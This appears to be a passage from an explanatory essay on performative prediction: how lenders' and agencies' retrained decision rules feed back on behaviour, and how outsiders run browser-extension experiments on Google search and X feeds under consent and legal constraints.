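A pilot can limit the damage to a small group, but that group may not respond like everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues consider an employment service that tests a model in Bavaria before using it across Germany. In the worst case, the pilot group does what the model predicts while the rest of the country does the opposite, so the model looks accurate until the national launch. They prove limits on the resulting error, assuming little more than that responses change smoothly. The limits get looser as the predictions change more people's outcomes. Using German labour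 market records from 1975 to 2017, they show how the limits loosen as the service assigns more jobseekers to training.

These guarantees cover the worst case, and the records didn't come from an experiment with the model. Rodemann and colleagues' trade-off is also less severe if the service randomises. A perturbation has to change behaviour for anyone to learn from it, and comparing randomly assigned groups shows how much of the change the model caused.

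### Deployed rules as instruments

A lender that has retrained for several months can use its own records to estimate how the default rate responds to its score, but the estimate can be wrong if something else changed the default rate. In the first two months, the lender's score rose from 0.10 to 0.14 and the default rate rose from 14% to 15.6%, which gives the correct slope of 0.4. If a drought in the second month had added 4 points to the default rate at every score, the rate would have been 19.6% and the slope would have appeared to be 1.4. The lender would then conclude that retraining will push its score up every month without settling. If it had instead assigned the two scores at random to different borrowers in the same month, the drought would have affected both groups equally, and the slope would still have been 0.4.

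*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) uses changes in a rule to test whether a feature affects the outcome or is only correlated with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a college tells a random half of its future applicants that it will give school grades more weight. Their school grades rise by an average of 0.2 points, and their college grades later rise by an average of 0.1. Each extra point in school grades therefore raises college grades by 0.5 points. If more weight on the SAT, an American admissions test, raises scores by 50 points but leaves college grades unchanged, higher SAT scores don't cause better college grades. The rule acts as an instrument, like the cutoff that moved jobseekers onto training courses.

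Harris and colleagues tested this with data modelled on 1,000 real student records. They set the true effect of school grades on college grades at 0.5 and that of SAT scores at zero, then simulated advantaged and disadvantaged applicants responding to a series of rules. Ordinary regression wrongly estimated that every 100 SAT points raised college grades by about 0.05 points, because advantaged applicants had higher SAT scores and also did better at college. The instrument method's estimates came close to the true values over 5,000 rounds. However, the simulated applicants behaved exactly as the method assumes, so the test can't show whether real applicants do.

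The method requires that the rule affect outcomes only through the features. A credit score that sets the interest rate fails this condition, because a higher rate may lead to more defaults even if borrowers' phone habits stay the same. The college must also choose its weights independently of who applies, and the applicants must know the weights. Harris and colleagues assume that the college sees the later grades of every applicant, but a real college sees only the grades of those it admits. Small perturbations are a problem here too, because the bound on the error is inversely proportional to the variance of the weights. Halving the standard deviation of the weights makes the bound four times as large.

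A college that only wants better college grades may not need to know which features affect them. It can compare later grades under different weights and shift towards weights that raise them. The instrument method estimates the effects of the weights on grades as one of its steps.

In a simulation with a single feature, Harris and colleagues also compared a method that takes people's responses into account with one that, like retraining, ignores them. The method that ignores responses moved in the wrong direction and never reached the best rule, just as the lender raised its score when it should have lowered it.

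### Rules with a cutoff

Most theories of retraining assume that a small change in the rule causes a small change in behaviour, which is false for rules with a cutoff. Suppose an employment office offers a course to everyone with a risk score of at least 0.5, and the course cuts a certain group's risk of long unemployment from 60% to 40%. If the office gives the group a score of 0.6, its members take the course and 40% stay unemployed. Retraining then lowers the score to 0.4, so nobody in the group gets the course and the rate goes back to 60%, which means that no single score is stable.

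*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gets around this by letting the office choose at random between several rules. If the office gives half of the group a score of 0.5 and the other half 0.499, half of the group takes the course and 50% of the whole group stays unemployed. No single score would have predicted this noticeably better, so the mixture is almost exactly stable. But the office is then assigning a useful course at random. If it can afford the places, it should offer the course to everyone.

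Farina and Perdomo's main result is a method that requires the office to try roughly $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ rules, where $d$ is the number of weights in the rule and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. This holds however people respond, and they prove that no method can do much better when $\varepsilon$ is small. Earlier methods needed a number of deployments that grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$. With 20 weights and an error of 0.01, the formula gives about 92 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors, but Farina and Perdomo suggest that a large social media platform may manage only a few dozen a year. The result is purely mathematical and concerns stable rules, which can be far from optimal.

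### Uncertainty after repeated retraining

A lender that retrains also needs to know how far its latest score may be from the stable one. The usual standard error reflects only the latest month's borrowers. But if chance made last month's score 1 point too high, this month's default rate will be about 0.4 points higher, and that error will carry into the next score.

Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, extend a method for tracking this that some of them first published in 2025. For a rule with one setting, the variance after the next round is

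$$V_{t+1} = g^2 V_t + \Sigma_t$$

Here $\Sigma_t$ is the variance from the new data alone, and $g$ is how much a change in the current rule moves the next one. For the lender, $g$ is 0.4. After many rounds, the true standard error is about 9% larger than the usual one, so the usual 95% confidence interval contains the stable score about 93% of the time. If $g$ were 0.9, it would do so about 61% of the time.

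Gao and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations in each of four settings. In two of them, a lender's interest rates drive away its safer borrowers. In the third, a school uses predictions to decide which students get help. In the fourth, which involves no people, a program learns when to use a language model's fast or slow mode. The table shows how often a nominal 95% range contained the stable rule.

| Setting | Rounds | Fitted once, no retraining | Retrained, latest round's uncertainty only | Retrained, uncertainty from all rounds |
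|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, weak response | 6 | 82.0% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Lending, strong response | 20 | 4.4% | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| Help for students | 24 | 80.4% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Choice of language model mode | 55 | 84.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

Retraining makes by far the biggest difference. Accounting for the uncertainty from earlier rounds matters only when people respond strongly to the rule, and a lender can't know in advance whether they will. Some figures exceed 95% because Gao and colleagues widen the range to allow for the remaining distance between the current rule and the stable one.

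To estimate $g$, a lender has to test a small change to each weight alongside every round of retraining, so a rule with 20 weights needs 20 extra arms each time. Only the two lending simulations tested this estimation. In the other simulations, the researchers already knew how the rule affected the data and used that knowledge instead of an estimate.

The method also assumes that people's response to a given rule does not change over time. Retraining 55 times at monthly intervals would take more than four years. Over that time, call prices and competitors' loans would change, and borrowers would share what they had learned about the formula, so the stable rule would probably change too.

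## Access, consent and experiments run from outside a platform

The company or office that runs a decision rule can randomise it at any time. Airbnb, for example, tested a fee change on 2.6 million listings in six days. Rival firms, regulators and academics who want to know what the rule does usually can't change it. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, notes that real-world experiments on a platform's features generally need the platform's cooperation, which is rare.

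When researchers work with a platform, the company also controls what the experimental version is compared with. Around the 2020 US election, Meta let academics randomise the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. Showing the newest posts first, instead of using Meta's own ranking, had no detectable effect on political polarisation. Critics later pointed out that Facebook had temporarily changed its ranking around the election, and that the control group saw the changed version.

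Outsiders can also use the tools that platforms sell to advertisers. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* used Meta's testing service to compare advertisements for Covid-19 vaccination in six countries. The researchers chose the wording, but Meta assigned users to the versions and gave the researchers only totals. Outsiders can't use such a service to test the rule that decides who sees the advertisements.

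Researchers can also use a browser extension, a small program that people add to their web browser. It can alter a page after the website sends it and before the user sees it, so researchers can randomise what volunteers see without changing the platform's software.

### Rearranging search results in the browser

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) used a browser extension to measure how far a search engine can steer clicks by rearranging its results. The question came from a competition case in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its search results and shown its own in an eye-catching box at the top. Google disputed the Commission's analysis of how many clicks this had redirected, but the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

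Each time a participant searched on Google, the researchers' extension, Powermeter, hid the page, chose one of seven layouts at random, rearranged the results and revealed the page, all in about 40 milliseconds. One layout was Google's own. Three swapped two of the top three results. Another hid the shopping boxes, another hid both the boxes and the advertisements at the top, and the last hid both and also swapped the first two results. People who reloaded a page or repeated a search got the same layout again. Powermeter recorded the position of each click, but not the search terms or the sites people visited.

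Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people made 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded clicks on pages that the extension couldn't read reliably, and all clicks from each person's first four days, when knowing they were in a study may have changed their behavior. This left 45,625 clicks. The table shows how many clicks the first Google result lost.

| Change to the page | Searches covered | Fall in clicks on the first result |
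|---|---|---|
| Moved down one place | All | 44% |
| Moved down two places | All | 63% |
| Shopping box added | Those with a shopping box | 23% |
| Box and advertisements added | Those with a shopping box | 44% |
| Box added and result moved down one place | Those with a shopping box | 53% |
| Box and advertisements added and result moved down one place | Those with a shopping box | 66% |

In the first row, the result's share of clicks fell from 43% to 24%. The paper's introduction gives this fall as 42%.

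The last four rows are less certain because only 3.2% of the clicks, about 1,500, came from searches with a shopping box. That is roughly 200 for each layout if the groups were equal. The 66% corresponds to a fall of about 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way. Powermeter never added anything to a page. The researchers treated the page without the box and advertisements as the starting point and Google's normal page as the change. The figures therefore apply to searches where Google already shows a box, and adding one to other searches might have a different effect.

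The result shown first got the most clicks, even when Google had ranked it second or third. If a search engine learned only from clicks, almost any order of the top results could therefore seem correct, much as a lender's stable score matches the defaults it produces. But the result Google ranked first got more clicks in first place than the other results did there, so Google's ranking contains information about what people want.

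### Performative power

The researchers use their results to estimate performative power, which measures how much an operator can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. For clicks on one search result, the definition is

$$P = \max_{a}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr\left[\,C_i(a) \neq C_i(0)\,\right]$$

$n$ is the number of searches, and $a$ is any layout the operator could use instead of the current one. $C_i(a)$ is 1 if the user clicks the result in search $i$ under layout $a$ and 0 otherwise, and $C_i(0)$ is the same for the current layout. The formula averages, over all searches, the chance that layout $a$ changes whether the user clicks, and $\max$ selects the layout with the highest average.

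An experiment gives only a lower bound on this quantity because it measures net changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a result moved down loses 25 clicks in every 100 searches but gains 6 from people who skip the first result. The formula counts all 31 changes, but an experiment shows only the difference of 19, because nobody makes the same search under both layouts. The estimate is also low because Google could make much larger changes than the researchers tried, such as moving a result to the second page.

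The bound applies to searches like those in the experiment. The participants were 85 people whom the researchers trusted and had contacted personally or by email, and they averaged about 540 clicks each. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for these people, but collecting more clicks from them wouldn't show how anyone else searches. The Commission had reported a similar loss for a two-place drop in the UK, which gives the result some outside support. The Bing results come from about 600 searches, too few to show much more than that position matters there too.

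A lasting change could also move fewer clicks than the experiment did. Participants saw rearranged results on only some searches, and they had already learned to trust the search engine's first result. If the first result got worse every day, they might learn to look further down the page, as Google's users learned to ignore bad advertisements. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that the layout of one search doesn't affect behaviour in the next, and they kept the changes small to make this assumption plausible. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's investigation, had to stop after a week because users reacted to the worse results.

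To apply the result to a competition case, an investigator also needs to know how much of a site's traffic depends on the search engine. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss an example in which 80% of a shopping site's referrals come from Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results. The Powermeter paper assumes a 66% loss in first place and a fifth less in second, and cautiously applies the lower figure, 53%, to both. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's referrals. The case concerned Google's shopping box, not advertisements, and the box and the lower position alone give a first-place loss of 53%. With that loss, the same calculation gives about 24%.

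### Reordering posts on X

An extension can also change what people read. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hostile political posts on X make Americans dislike the other party more. *Science* published the study in November 2025 under a new title.

The extension sent each batch of posts to a server, where a language model scored the political ones on eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or distrust of facts that favour the other side. Posts with at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts much further down the treatment group's feed. In the other, it added hostile posts that X had recommended to other participants from the same party. Each experiment had its own control group with an unchanged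 feed and the same loading delay. The treatment lasted seven days in the summer of 2024, after three days without changes.

The table gives the differences from the control groups, with 95% ranges in brackets. Warmth is how people feel about supporters of the other party, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | More hostile posts (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
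| Warmth, the day after the experiment | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth, in short surveys within the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, from 0 to 100, within the feed | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects on warmth to about three years of growing hostility between American parties. They measured warmth no later than a day after the treatment, so nobody knows how long the effects last. They could no longer detect the effects on anger and sadness in the final survey.

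The researchers had planned for a 95% chance of detecting effects of 2 and 2.5 degrees, but judging by the margins of error, the chance was only a little over half. The estimates are therefore probably somewhat too large. However, the two experiments used different people and both gave the predicted result. By a rough calculation, results this strong in both would occur by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. Demand effects are also unlikely to explain the results, since 74% of participants noticed no change in their experience of X.

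Of the 5,626 people who began the screening task, 1,256 finished the study. Many of the rest had the wrong device or browser, since the extension worked only on computers, and the researchers excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political. The results apply to politically engaged people who read X on a computer and are willing to install a researcher's software.

Extension experiments also don't capture how the people being ranked, such as those who write posts on X, respond to a ranking rule. If X itself pushed hostile posts down for everyone, some writers would notice that they were losing readers and change their tone, or learn to phrase the same hostility so that the model didn't detect it. In the experiment, writers lost almost no readers, so they had no reason to change. Powermeter has the same limitation, because no website redesigned its pages in response to 85 people's rearranged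 results.

### Consent and the objection to experiments

Participants in both extension studies agreed to take part. In January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the feeds of nearly 700,000 users for a week without asking them. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts.

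The effect was tiny, but the study caused an outcry. The users had accepted Facebook's general data policy but had not agreed to an experiment on their mood, and they could not opt out. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run it. The journal later published a statement of concern. Hancock is also an author of the X study, in which the researchers asked for consent.

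The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and others reply that people don't consent to untested rules either. Facebook decides every day which posts to show, and no user agrees to each new formula. In her Nautilus article *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, Meyer argues that without experiments, practices depend on the intuitions of whoever runs a company or a hospital.

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, tested how people judge a policy applied to everyone and an experiment comparing two policies, in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to prevent infections by printing a safety checklist on doctors' badges or on posters. Participants rated the appropriateness of the badges at 3.93 out of 5, the posters at 4.35, and an experiment comparing them at 2.74.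 No version mentioned consent. In the four studies whose comments the researchers analysed, 18% of people who read about an experiment complained about missing consent or notice, compared with under 1% of those who read about a policy for everyone.

Critics suspect that people who object to an experiment may really be objecting to one of the policies it tests. If 20 of 100 people dislike policy A and a different 20 dislike policy B, each policy gets 20% disapproval but an experiment that includes both gets 40%, even though nobody minds experiments themselves. The table applies this reasoning to the seven scenarios from one of Meyer's studies, using the percentage of people who found each decision inappropriate.

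| Scenario | Policy A | Policy B | A + B | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5 | 8.8 | 24.3 | 21.2 |
| Autonomous vehicles | 11.5 | 19.0 | 30.5 | 28.0 |
| Retirement plans | 19.4 | 19.4 | 38.8 | 36.8 |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4 | 9.9 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| Relieving poverty | 24.0 | 10.7 | 34.7 | 35.0 |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1 | 27.8 | 39.9 | 31.7 |
| Basic income | 20.6 | 18.9 | 39.5 | 21.9 |

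Objections to the experiment never clearly exceed the sum of objections to the two policies, so dislike of the policies could explain nearly all of them. This comparison is the most favourable one for the critics, because some people probably dislike both policies and the sum counts them twice. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) report in *Experimentation Aversion* that the aversion disappeared in all seven scenarios they tested once they corrected the statistical analysis.

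Other results are harder to explain this way. Participants had no reason to prefer either of two approved blood pressure drugs, labelled only A and B, but they still rated an experiment comparing them much lower than a doctor giving every patient the same drug (d = 0.96). The effect was smaller when patients got whichever doctor was free, and one repetition of that version found almost no effect (d = 0.15). In five further studies, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, found that people often disapprove of an experiment even if they approve of both policies in it. A 2023 paper by a team including Panagiotis Mitkidis, who is quoted in Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, found no general aversion to experiments. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply that the paper's long descriptions of hospitals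 may have tired participants out.

People's choices may be better evidence of whether they accept experiments than their ratings of hypothetical ones. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) asked Germans about a programme that helps low-income households replace old refrigerators. Only 39% thought that randomly comparing two ways to promote it was the morally best option. When a separate group of 500 made a choice that could decide what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment, as did 67% of 75 welfare officials and practitioners. Participants could later earn money by predicting how the households behaved, so they had a financial reason to want the data. The promotions, a letter and a reminder inside the refrigerator, were also harmless.

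This is good evidence that the public would tolerate such an experiment. But the people who chose it were not the households in it, and majority approval does not replace those households' consent.

### Withheld benefits, deception and harm to controls

Meyer and colleagues defend experiments only when nobody knows which option is better and either would be acceptable for everyone. An employment office that already knows its training course works can't use this argument to deny it to a control group. If the office has 500 places for 1,000 eligible people, though, half must miss out, and a lottery trains just as many people as any other method. But a lottery may put fewer people into work. If the course gets 16 in every 100 people into work, but caseworkers can pick a group in which it would help 20 in every 100, filling the 500 places by lottery means 20 fewer people in work. If the office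 can afford to train everyone eventually, it can randomise the start dates instead.

Deliberate harm is harder to defend. Piccardi and colleagues expected that showing people more hostile posts would make them more hostile, and it did. They argue that this created no extra risk, because X already reorders feeds and every added post was already on X. Participants had also consented and could leave at any time. But the researchers didn't measure whether the hostility faded, so they can't say the harm was temporary. The experiment with fewer hostile posts answers much the same question without this problem.

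Deceptive experiments can't be justified by pointing out that people don't consent to untested rules either. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid revealed that it had told some poorly matched pairs that they were good matches, to see whether the suggestion alone would make them get on. Few users would accept such false scores as a policy for everyone. Researchers can often avoid lying by withholding information instead. Indonesia's census, for example, asked about televisions without telling households that the answers would not be used. Even so, households may have hidden a television or worried needlessly about owning one. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends explaining an experiment to people afterwards if telling them beforehand would spoil it.

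An experiment can harm people who receive no treatment. In the training-course example, half of the applicants were told the selection rule, and five of the others lost their places as a result. Asking only the treated applicants for consent would leave out the ones who were harmed. Randomising whole towns avoids this problem.

### What the law gives researchers

Academics have lost some of their access to platform data. X ended its free data service for researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) argues that this leaves outsiders unable to check whether new protections work, such as the time limits for American teenagers that Meta agreed to in 2026. The problem is real, though this conclusion is unsurprising from Boutopoulou, who works for a publicly funded taskforce on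 data access.

The EU's Digital Services Act goes furthest in opening platform data to researchers. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use each month. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to this group in August 2026. Article 40 requires these companies to give data to approved researchers who study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or to children. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

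Article 40 covers access to data but includes no right to experiment, so it doesn't oblige a company to change what anyone sees. The nearest thing is in the Commission's detailed rules of 2025, which list the results of a platform's own A/B tests (randomised comparisons) among the data that researchers can request. Those results would help researchers check a company's claims about a change it has tested, but wouldn't let them test a change the company would rather avoid. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, adds that the law never defines "data", which lets platforms offer only aggregated, ready-made datasets. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, summarises a conference talk that also treated the access as useful but imperfect.

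Outside researchers would still need randomisation even if they had more data. If Meta introduces its time limits for all American teenagers on the same day, researchers with perfect records can still only compare teenagers before and after the change. If Meta introduced the limits in randomly chosen states first, researchers could measure the effect without running an experiment themselves.

Browser extensions work without a platform's permission, but the platform can retaliate. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose extension collected the political advertisements that volunteers saw. Companies can also redesign their pages so that an extension stops working. Desktop browser extensions can't alter what people see in a phone app.

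Lenders, employers and welfare offices mostly fall outside the Digital Services Act. A browser extension is little use for studying them, because it can change the page a borrower sees but can't approve a loan. Outsiders can send a lender invented applications to learn which features it rewards, but this deceives the lender and measures its rule, not how borrowers respond to it. Björkegren and colleagues didn't need a lender's cooperation because they wrote their own rules and paid people according to them.
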